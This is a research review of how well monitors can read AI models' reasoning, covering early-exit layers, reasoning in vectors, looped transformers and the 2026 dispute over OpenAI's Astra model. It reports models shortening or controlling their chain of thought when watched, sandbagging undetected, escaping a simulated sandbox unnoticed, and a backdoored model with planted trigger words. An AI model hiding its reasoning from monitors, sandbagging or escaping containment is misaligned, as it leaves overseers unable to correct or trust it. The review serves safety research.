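Ending the thinking section early may not stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the marker that ends the thinking section and found that some models continued to reason in the answer. Depending on the stopping method, this happened in 23 to 34 percent of cases for QwQ-32B and 16 to 28 percent for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but in under 3 percent for two other models. A monitor that reads only the thinking section would miss this reasoning, so it should also read the answer.

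### Probes on layers that did not run

Boppana and colleagues could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer only from the second half of its layers, which are the layers that final exits skip. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so the score of a simple probe w on layer 28 is

w · h₂₈ = w · h₂₀ + w · (u₂₁ + … + u₂₈)

where u₂₁ to u₂₈ are the updates from layers 21 to 28. If a token exits at layer 20 and the software passes the frozen state upwards, the second term disappears. The probe still gives a score, but if that term normally carries the warning sign, the score may look innocent. A system that leaves the layer empty would at least make the gap obvious.

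How much early exit affects a probe depends on which layers tokens exit at. In the Geodesic project's 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL factor of 1, a probe on layer 26 or higher would read a frozen state for 47 percent of tokens. A probe on layer 20 would do so for far fewer, because most exits happen at layers 20 to 25.

A skipped layer computes nothing, so unlike a separate drafter, it can't hide reasoning from the probe. Everything the model has computed about the token is in the layers that ran. An operator can therefore fit probes at or below the earliest exit, or fit a separate probe for each exit layer and record where every token stopped. But an early layer may not yet represent the behaviour clearly enough. The operator could also run the skipped layers just for the probe, but this would give up much of the saving from early exit.

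Systems that skip layers selectively need more testing because the skipping can depend on server load. vSkipper skips layers only when the server is busy enough for it to save time, which on one type of GPU means about 200,000 tokens in the cache. The same prompt may run through every layer when traffic is light and skip several when it is heavy, or skipping may start partway through an answer. A probe threshold set on a quiet test server could then produce a different rate of false alarms under real traffic, so the operator should measure the rate with skipping both on and off.

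## What can a monitor recover when reasoning steps are vectors?

When a model reasons in vectors, a monitor has no chain of thought to read, so it has to probe the vectors or translate them into words. In the most direct comparison so far, such monitors did about as well as monitors of written reasoning on mathematics, but were less reliable on everyday questions. However, the models were small, and the monitors only had to detect whether a model had copied a hint, which takes hardly any reasoning.

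### How a vector takes the place of a token

The best-known method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In Coconut's latent mode, the top-layer vector itself becomes the next input, in place of a token's embedding:

Text mode: input at position t+1 = E(xₜ₊₁)

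Latent mode: input at position t+1 = hₜ

A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. After a fixed number of vectors, another marker switches it back to text for the answer.

There are no known correct vectors to train on, so training starts from written solutions and replaces their steps with vectors in stages. For school mathematics, the model first learns to write the whole chain of thought. Two vectors then replace the first written step, four replace the first two steps, and six replace the first three. The last stage removes any remaining text before the answer. The loss covers only the text after the vectors, so a vector need not contain the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what follows.

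GPT-2 solved 34.1 percent of GSM8k problems with these stages but 14.4 percent without them, slightly fewer than a model that answered without any reasoning. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* attributes such failures to a weak training signal. If training corrects only the answer, most of the gradient reaches the first vector and little reaches the later ones.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with distillation, using one model as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model learns to write a CoT and an answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Both versions pass through the colon in "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's:

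L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

L_KD = (1/M) · Σₗ |h_teacher(l) − h_student(l)|

The first two terms are ordinary losses on the text. The index l runs over the model's M layers, and α, β and γ weight the terms. The teacher's CoT omits its last step because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step and keep little of the reasoning in its activations. When Shen and colleagues put the step back, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7 to 31.7 percent.

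CODI leaves open which vector should represent which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, settle this with a decoder, a second language model that learns to write out step k from vector k alone:

L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁, …, yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

where zₖ is the k-th vector and yₖ,ₜ is the t-th token of the k-th written step. The gradient flows through the decoder into the vectors. SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI. The main model doesn't need the decoder to answer, so a developer can discard it after training or keep it as a tool for reading the vectors.

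### The same problem in four forms

In one GSM8k problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, print what a monitor could read when different models work out the daily income:

| What the monitor reads | Content |
|---|---|
| Written CoT | 16 − 3 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = 18; the answer is 18 |
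| Output of CODI or SIM-CoT | The answer is 18 |
| Their vectors through the logit lens | Ten candidate tokens for each vector |
| SIM-CoT's vectors through its decoder | First 16 − 7 = 9, then 16 − 9 = 7 twice, then 9 × 2 = 18, followed by 16 × 2 = 32 and finally 24 − 8 = 16; the answer is 18 |

Coconut's output also contains only the answer. The decoder's version includes a correct solution, but four of its six steps don't contribute to it, and a reader who didn't know the solution would have to guess which steps mattered.

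*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example of the logit lens applied to Coconut, using a problem about the total time spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The most likely tokens along the sequence of vectors include 30, 40 and 70, in that order, with formatting markers in between. These numbers are the two products and their sum.

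### Seven passes between readable tokens

With six vectors, the model runs seven passes between the question and the first token of its answer. For the hypothetical 32-layer model from earlier, this raises opaque serial depth from 2,560 to 17,920 steps. A written CoT for these problems takes about 25 tokens, or about 64,000 steps. Using six vectors instead cuts the total number of steps by more than two-thirds, but the longest stretch a monitor can't read becomes seven times as long.

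The models in the experiments are much smaller. Most results below come from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. By Sheffield and colleagues' rule of thumb, one pass over a text of 256 tokens takes about 1,100 sequential steps, so seven passes take about 7,700. A single pass of Llama-3-70B over a text of 32,768 tokens takes about 6,700 steps. These small latent models have only slightly more room for unwritten sequential reasoning than an ordinary large model that thinks in text. A large model that passed on a thousand vectors would have far more, and nobody has tested monitors on one.

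### Can a monitor tell that a model used a hint?

Ferreira and colleagues added a sentence to each question in which the user suggests an answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They ran every question with and without the hint and labelled each case as follows:

Y = 1 if the answer with the hint differs from the answer without it and equals the hinted answer; otherwise Y = 0

The monitor saw only the run with the hint and had to predict Y. The hints were always correct, so an answer that matched the hint may also mean that the model solved the problem itself. With wrong hints, a monitor could just check for a match, because a model seldom reaches a particular wrong answer on its own.

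All four models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answered directly, one wrote a CoT, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT. The questions came from GSM8k, a set of arithmetic problems, and ECQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues also used SVAMP, which has more arithmetic problems, and SIQA, which has questions about social situations, to see whether monitors still worked on unfamiliar material.

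The latent models initially used hints poorly. On GSM8k, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5 to 30.7 percent. The researchers therefore trained all the models to use hints, until each answered more than 90 percent of hinted questions correctly. Accuracy without hints hardly changed. The researchers saved copies of each model during this training to compare monitors at many levels of hint use.

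They tried four kinds of monitor:

- Exact match raises an alarm whenever the answer equals the hint.
- A prompted language model, Qwen3-14B, judges whether the written reasoning justifies the answer. Only the model with a written CoT got this monitor.
- A fine-tuned language model reads the hinted question and the output, and for latent models it may also get the logit lens tokens or the decoder's text.
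- A probe reads the activations at the answer.

Exact match had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.74. The others did better in almost every case:

| Reasoning | Monitor | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fine-tuned, output | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| None | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written CoT | Prompted | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written CoT | Fine-tuned, output | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
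| Written CoT | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Fine-tuned, output | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Fine-tuned, with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, output | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
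| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

(The paper gives the SVAMP and SIQA averages and their difference from GSM8k and ECQA. The GSM8k and ECQA figures here come from subtraction and may be off by 0.01.)

On GSM8k, the probe scored about 0.90 regardless of how the model reasoned, and the logit lens brought the performance of text monitors on latent models close to that of monitors reading a written CoT. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

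The tasks differ because a model that copies a hint in mathematics often contradicts its own working. In one case the written steps end with 90 / 7.5 = 12, and the model then gives 13 as its answer. Such contradictions appeared in 79 percent of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4 percent of the others. On ECQA the figures were only 26 and 7 percent, because a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any option. Replacing the explanations for hint-reliant answers with ones from unrelated questions raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

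The conclusion fits the mathematics results better than the everyday questions, where the reasoning mode did make a difference. Between ECQA and SIQA, the CODI probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and the SIM-CoT probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The probes on the other two models lost only 0.05 and 0.06.

### Why the result may not extend to agents

The probe worked just as well on the model that did no intermediate reasoning, so it must detect some trace of copying in the activations at the answer. We can infer little from its success about whether a monitor could follow a long chain of reasoning in vectors. Korbak and colleagues' case for CoT monitoring concerns tasks that a model can't do without such a chain, and a model can copy an answer from the prompt without one.

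Ferreira and colleagues also tested monitors given only the reasoning, without the answer. On GSM8k, reading the text mostly worked better than probing when the CoT was written, but probing worked better when the reasoning steps were vectors. Both methods scored lower on ECQA.

A more practical limitation is that every monitor of the latent models, except exact match, was trained on labelled examples of this particular behaviour. The prompted monitor scored 0.88 on GSM8k without any, by reading the written CoT. If an agent misbehaved in a way nobody had anticipated, there would be no examples to train a probe on, but a person or a language model might still recognise the problem in plain text.

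Even with an AUROC of 0.90, a monitor catches only about 30 percent of misbehaving runs at a false positive rate of 1 percent, assuming the scores of innocent and misbehaving runs follow bell curves of equal width.

The written solutions on GSM8k average just over three steps, whereas agents may write thousands of tokens. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that they trained the models to use hints, so this hint use may look different from hint use that arises by itself. They tested only one behaviour and did not test looped transformers. They leave open whether the signal would persist after reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to hide it.

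### Turning vectors back into words

Decoding the vectors might show a monitor what the model was working on, while a probe gives only a single score. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They took the ten most likely tokens at each vector and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known correct solution. When the search could also use numbers from the question, they found a complete solution for 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models solved. The best of five solutions to other problems matched in only 2 to 8 percent of cases, so chance doesn't explain the results. Without the numbers from the question, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8 and 17 percent, because their vectors contain the results of steps but seldom the numbers that went into them.

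When the solution isn't known in advance, as is normal for a monitor, Dilgren and Wiegreffe list the calculations that could have produced each decoded number. They then change a number in the question and check whether the decoded number changes as expected. With Coconut on GPT-2, they confirmed a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67 percent when each step had to pass all three. For wrong answers, where an explanation would be most useful, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

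Vector reasoning may also be harder to read when problems take more steps or the model is larger. Shen and colleagues looked for the correct intermediate results among the five most likely tokens and found them in 97 percent of solved problems with one step, 84 percent with two and 75 percent with three. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model reduced the share of confirmed solutions by up to 49 percentage points, while the share for CODI changed by at most 8.

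### Did the model use what the tools decode?

Hao and colleagues made Coconut switch back to words after one or two vectors, then measured which concept it was most likely to name next. In one logic puzzle with made-up words, the most likely concept after one vector was "lempus", at 33 percent. After two, it was "rorpus", at 87 percent, which belongs to a different branch of the puzzle. They concluded that the vectors keep several paths open at once, as in a breadth-first search.

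Dilgren and Wiegreffe then ended latent mode early on the same kind of puzzle. The models almost always gave the same answer, even with no vectors, so they hardly needed any search the vectors may have contained. In models trained to answer in several modes, answering directly scored within 0.4 points of reasoning in vectors. Hao and colleagues' results also support this conclusion, because a model that went through the same training stages without any vectors scored 95.5 percent, compared with 97.0 for Coconut.

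The vectors do matter in mathematics, but decoding them into words may miss some of the information they hold. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the intermediate results and operators that they could decode from CODI's vectors. It solved 35.7 percent of the problems, compared with CODI's 43.7 percent, though the two models were also trained differently, which could explain some of the gap.

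SIM-CoT's decoder can mislead in the opposite way, because it always writes a well-formed step. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, it repeatedly produced "People generally have a vacation in a house". For a problem about newspaper deliveries, it produced the step 1980 − 198 = 1710, which is wrong and includes a number that isn't in the question. Wei and colleagues show much cleaner examples, such as a four-step solution about watermelons, but their figures leave out the vectors after the last step, which decode to repetitions of the answer.

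Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Changing the question shows whether a vector depends on it, but not whether the vector affects the answer. A stronger test would alter the vector to represent a different number and check whether the answer changed to match. Ferreira and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Cywiński and colleagues, who swapped activations in CODI and found that its vectors can store intermediate results.

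Developers may keep the vectors readable, because readability and accuracy have so far gone together. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports that models solve more problems when a decoder can recover more of the written steps from their vectors. In one failed training run that Wei and colleagues analysed, the vectors became nearly identical and decoded almost entirely to numbers without operators, while accuracy fell to 12.5 percent. But all these models learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining.

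### Probing for a planted motive

Hint use is a mild form of misbehaviour. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) looked for something closer to a hidden bad intention. Ramjee used Coconut's training stages to teach GPT-2 to reason about everyday moral choices, and planted two trigger words. With the arming trigger alone, the model learned to reason immorally but still give a moral recommendation. The release trigger had no effect alone, but with both triggers the model learned to give an immoral recommendation. In tests, 94.2 percent of recommendations were moral without triggers, 91.7 percent with the arming trigger alone, and 12.4 percent with both.

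Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger, then tested whether the probes could distinguish runs with only the arming trigger from runs with neither. The recommendations look alike in these last two groups. The probes' AUROC fell steadily from 0.951 at the first vector to 0.651 at the sixth. Ramjee infers that the model plans harm and then suppresses the plan, and recommends that monitors concentrate on the early vectors.

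The probe could succeed just by detecting the arming trigger in the prompt, because in both training and testing the word is present in one group and absent from the other. The word's trace might also fade over successive vectors, which would produce the same decline. A trigger word that didn't affect the reasoning would have been a useful control. The experiment shows that the vectors can reveal a difference between two runs when the output doesn't, but not that the difference is an immoral plan.

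### The accuracy gap in 2026

Reasoning in vectors is still less accurate than written reasoning on problems that require several steps. On GSM8k, Ferreira and colleagues measured 61.9 percent accuracy for a written CoT, 56.1 for SIM-CoT, 55.5 for CODI and 25.5 for answering directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found 59.4 percent for a written CoT with the same Llama model, 56.0 for CODI and 35.7 for Coconut. On ECQA, both latent models beat the written CoT, but answering directly was better still.

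The gap also seems to be wider in larger models. Wei and colleagues compared four sizes on GSM8k:

| Model | Direct answer | Written CoT | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 71.7% | 64.1% |

The GPT-2 version of SIM-CoT builds on Coconut, and the others build on CODI. At 8 billion parameters, SIM-CoT averaged 65.2 percent on three other sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 62.6 percent for written CoT. But the written CoTs in these comparisons are bare equations of about 25 tokens, a much weaker baseline than the long reasoning of current models.

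In return, developers get faster answers, with CODI answering 2.7 times as fast as a model that wrote equations and 5.9 times as fast as one that wrote full sentences. But speculative decoding already makes written reasoning about four times as fast on some models, with no loss of accuracy, so speed is a weak reason to switch to vectors.

Reinforcement learning is another obstacle, because it usually improves a model by comparing different attempts at the same problem, and CODI produces the same vectors every time. Shen and colleagues suggest adding controlled randomness. Training is also slow, because the model has to compute the vectors one after another, whereas it can process all the tokens of a written solution in parallel.

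## Do looped layers explain why recent models are harder to monitor?

Looped layers may explain part of the recent decline in monitorability, but probably not all of it. A looped transformer can do more reasoning before writing each token, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design. But Astra is also much better than earlier OpenAI models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, which looping doesn't obviously explain. Testers have also found similar problems in models from Google and Anthropic, while the reports of looping concern only Astra.

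### Several loops at one position

Coconut and CODI pass vectors from one position in the text to the next. A looped transformer stays at one position and runs some or all of its layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it chooses a token. Researchers also call this recurrent depth. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has three parts:

1. Opening layers, P, turn the text so far into vectors.
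2. A looped block, B, starts from random numbers and updates them R times. On every loop it also receives the output of the opening layers.
3. Closing layers, C, turn the final state into a prediction.

In symbols:

sᵣ = B(sᵣ₋₁, P(x)) for r = 1, …, R

p(next token) = Softmax(W · C(s_R))

The looped block starts from new random numbers at each new position. If each loop reads only the keys and values that the same loop stored at earlier positions, information in the KV cache can't get from a late loop back to an early one, so long reasoning must still pass through the written tokens. Some designs save memory by letting all the loops share one cache. An early loop can then read what a late loop computed at the previous position, and a chain of reasoning steps that are never written out can continue from one token to the next.

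Without such sharing, the number of layers between readable tokens is

depth = L_P + R · L_B + L_C

where each L is the number of layers in that part. Huginn has two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers, so 32 loops make it 132 layers deep and 64 loops make it 260.

The hypothetical 32-layer model from earlier takes 2,560 dependent steps per token. If it looped all its layers, it would take 5,120 steps with two loops, 10,240 with four and 81,920 with 32. Two loops add as many dependent steps between readable tokens as passing on one vector does in Coconut. But a model that passes on vectors can keep adding more before it outputs a readable token, whereas a looped model has to output a token after R loops.

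The design in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) does not have this limit. Its decoder passes its final hidden state from each token to the next, so after t tokens the hidden path has crossed t times the number of decoder layers. With 32 decoder layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 32,000 layers, compared with 64 for a 32-layer model that loops twice. The two designs therefore have very different consequences for monitoring, though both are called "looped". Zhang notes that it is not yet established whether the recurrent design improves reasoning.

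### How many loops do models use?

The published models have used fewer loops as they have grown:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion active | 2 |

Loops save memory by letting a developer get more out of a given number of weights, but they don't save computation. Two loops through 32 layers take about as much arithmetic as one run through 64. Researchers have long found that, for the same computing budget, adding parameters works better than adding loops. Loopie's developers present their model, which uses only two loops, as overcoming this disadvantage.

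Extra loops can also make a model worse. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes "latent overthinking", in which later loops overwrite correct intermediate results and can even undo a finished solution. To fix this, the paper adds a learned connection that controls how much of each update is kept. With it, a model with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9 percent of a set of very hard sudokus and was still improving after 20,000 effective steps. A sudoku solver is very different from a language model, but the result suggests that today's low loop counts may reflect a training problem that researchers can solve.

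Loops may also shorten the text that a monitor reads. *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) describes adding loops to Qwen4-35B-A3B, an existing open model. General accuracy was about the same, at 82.6 percent compared with 82.0. On structured planning and bug-fixing, the looped version matched the original's accuracy with half as many thinking tokens. This is one developer's test, and half the tokens doesn't necessarily mean half the information. But Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so shortening them this way would probably make monitoring harder.

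### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming Astra model with recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

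AI experts immediately raised concerns. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who called the choice "potentially reckless". In July, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Wildeford pointed out that reading the models' CoTs was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

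Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about CoT monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and criticised *The Information* for causing undue alarm.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is very different from a model that reasons in thousands of vectors. A 32-layer model that loops twice can do no more hidden sequential reasoning than an ordinary 64-layer model, and nobody treated ordinary models of that depth as an emergency. The looped model may be slightly easier to understand because it uses the same weights on both loops.

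But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of layers or steps. The comparison also leaves out the models between GPT-4 and Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has half the depth of GPT-4, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol and the statement would still be true. We also can't infer from the ratio how many loops OpenAI used in training, which could be more than the released model runs.

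Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors may copy the technique and add more loops if OpenAI makes it respectable. Pachocki expected CoT monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published a few days later, repeated that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was diminishing.

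### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI confirmed in Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model, that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The tests used three monitors. One read only the CoT, another read only the actions and final output, and the third read everything, as OpenAI's own monitoring of Astra does. For each monitor, OpenAI reported recall, the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor caught.

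In ordinary conditions, the monitor's recall fell mainly because Astra writes less reasoning. When Astra wrote enough, the reasoning usually still contained the information the monitor needed. The largest losses came on tests of destructive actions, covert sabotage and health questions, while on some other tests the CoT remained almost perfectly informative.

The change in CoT controllability was far larger. Researchers measure this by telling a model to leave something out of its reasoning, or to reason in a particular style, and counting how often it complies. For CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and Astra in 60.9 percent. A model that can control its reasoning on request could also do so without being told to, although following the instruction is not itself misbehaviour.

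When Astra was doing something it shouldn't and knew that a monitor was reading its chain of thought (CoT), it shortened its reasoning more than it did otherwise. It occasionally escaped a monitor that read only the CoT, but monitors that also read its actions still worked reliably. OpenAI was less confident about catching sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Astra could sandbag without revealing it when told to, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch a model that tried this covertly.

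When OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems to solve on the side, Astra could not hide the reasoning it needed to write down. A monitor that read everything and knew to look for irrelevant mathematics detected this reasoning every time. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no written reasoning.

This inference is too strong. A model can write down information that helps with a harmful plan without stating the plan. For example, an agent that lists which servers restart at night may be doing maintenance or preparing to evade it. The mathematics test doesn't cover such cases, because the working for an unrelated problem looks out of place wherever it appears.

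### Pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In November, OpenAI published the study of causes by Pachocki and colleagues. It examines two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model reasons without a CoT, and how well it controls the CoT it writes. A monitor can fail in either case, because the evidence is missing or because the model has chosen what to show. The study considers four stages or features of development:

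| What changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers perplexity | Better reasoning without a CoT |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without a CoT |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the CoT |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the CoT |

Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect. A model could reason well without a CoT and still write all its reasoning down, or be able to control its CoT but never use that ability to hide anything. Even so, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoTs as developers scale them up.

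An architectural change such as looping belongs with the first kind of problem in the table, in which the model needs fewer written steps. Astra's large increase in control, which the study links to training, belongs with the second. Extra depth might help a little with control, since a model has more to compute for each token when it must solve a problem and control its wording at the same time. But nobody seems to have shown that loops increase control.

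The finding on reinforcement learning is also the opposite of an earlier one. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their CoTs. Larger models had more control, but it fell with longer reasoning and with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. If more of this training once reduced control and now increases it, the content of the training must matter as well as the amount.

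Outside evidence also supports this. METR (2026) fine-tuned models to follow instructions about how they should reason, and the models' control over their reasoning on a separate test rose by an average of 5.9 percent. The two tests are similar, but the gain was still 5.0 percent after METR removed the type of instruction that overlapped most. So a developer can unintentionally increase control by teaching a model to follow instructions very closely. Training on text written by other models could have a similar effect if the text contains tidy, edited reasoning that the new model learns to imitate. Pretraining data also now include many discussions of how AI companies monitor CoTs, and the system card does not examine whether these contributed.

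### Why better prediction means more unwritten reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A model that always assigned a 10% probability to each of ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10. The logarithm of perplexity is the average next-token loss, which pretraining reduces directly.

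One likely reason this helps a model to reason without writing is that people leave out most of their working. Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no working. If we treat 408 as one token, a model that gives it a probability of 10 percent has a loss of 2.30, and one that gives it 80 percent has a loss of 0.22. The model can't write out the multiplication first, because the next token in the text is the answer, so it can reduce the loss only by recalling the product or computing it in a single forward pass. The same is true of a chess commentary that gives the best move, or a bug report that names the faulty line, so predicting such text better requires more computation that isn't written out.

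Much of perplexity has nothing to do with reasoning, though, since a model also lowers it by learning names, spelling and style. Larger models tend to be better at these and at reasoning, so a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes better reasoning.

The correlation does seem strong. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) collected evidence from several sources, including a check of 25 open models, and found that models with lower perplexity before fine-tuning consistently do better without a CoT afterwards. draganover estimates that one of OpenAI's internal models can do tasks without visible reasoning that take a person 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and expects this to reach an hour by 2027 if the trend continues. These details come from Barlark's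 *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary, so they deserve some caution.

OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line. Astra appears to lie on the line, but a point far from the others pulls the line towards itself. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. Something other than lower perplexity seems to have helped. These figures may be too high, because a standard deviation estimated from a few earlier models can easily be too small.

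Loops complicate the comparison further because they can lower perplexity themselves. In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026), looped models trained on 400 billion tokens outperformed OLMo3, an open model without loops, at three sizes. At 700 million parameters, the looped model was 1.7 times as data-efficient, meaning it needed far less text to reach the same loss. At 3 billion parameters, the looped model's perplexity was 0.75 lower. If Astra's loops also lowered its perplexity, part of their effect would appear to come from better pretraining in a chart of perplexity against unwritten reasoning.

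None of this settles how multi-token prediction (MTP) affects monitoring. The summary of the study by Pachocki and colleagues mentions "some architectural changes" but not MTP. The study's only connection to MTP is therefore through perplexity, which standard MTP made slightly worse in Teoh's small models.

### The British institute's tests

If loops were the main cause, other companies' models should be less affected. The best available comparison is the December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several developers before release. In the report's technical version, Taylor and colleagues describe a decline in monitorability that has in some respects been faster than the institute expected.

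The clearest sign of a sudden change is that Astra can solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result. The institute also had little time and could not complete its tests of how monitorable Astra is as an agent.

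In another test, models were told to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't measure how often they would do this unprompted.

In a third experiment, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent. The newest model tested, from a developer the institute did not name, did so in 32 percent.

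The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos refused, which were 64 percent of the total, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

This experiment is evidence about capability more than about the CoT. The monitor couldn't read any reasoning, so it made no difference to the monitor whether a model wrote its plan down. A more capable model took actions that looked less suspicious.

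All these results are harder to interpret because models can suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its CoT. A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test may be easier or harder to monitor in real use than in tests. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its previous models.

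The AISI report describes monitors as still useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but finds no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

### Capability, architecture or training?

Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the company's researchers believed most of Astra's decline came from a jump in intelligence, not from architectural changes or from training that put direct pressure on the CoT. Three observations support this view. Unwritten reasoning has improved with perplexity across many models, most of which have no loops. Models from other companies show similar trends. More capable models also need fewer written steps for a given task, so they leave less evidence even if they have no tendency to hide their reasoning.

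The main objection is the size of the change. On the general trend, Astra would have reached perhaps 5 to 9 minutes on the institute's mathematics problems, well short of 40. "Capability" is also a loose explanation, because loops, better data and more training all make a model more capable. Attributing the decline to capability doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether a developer could have built an equally capable model with a smaller decline.

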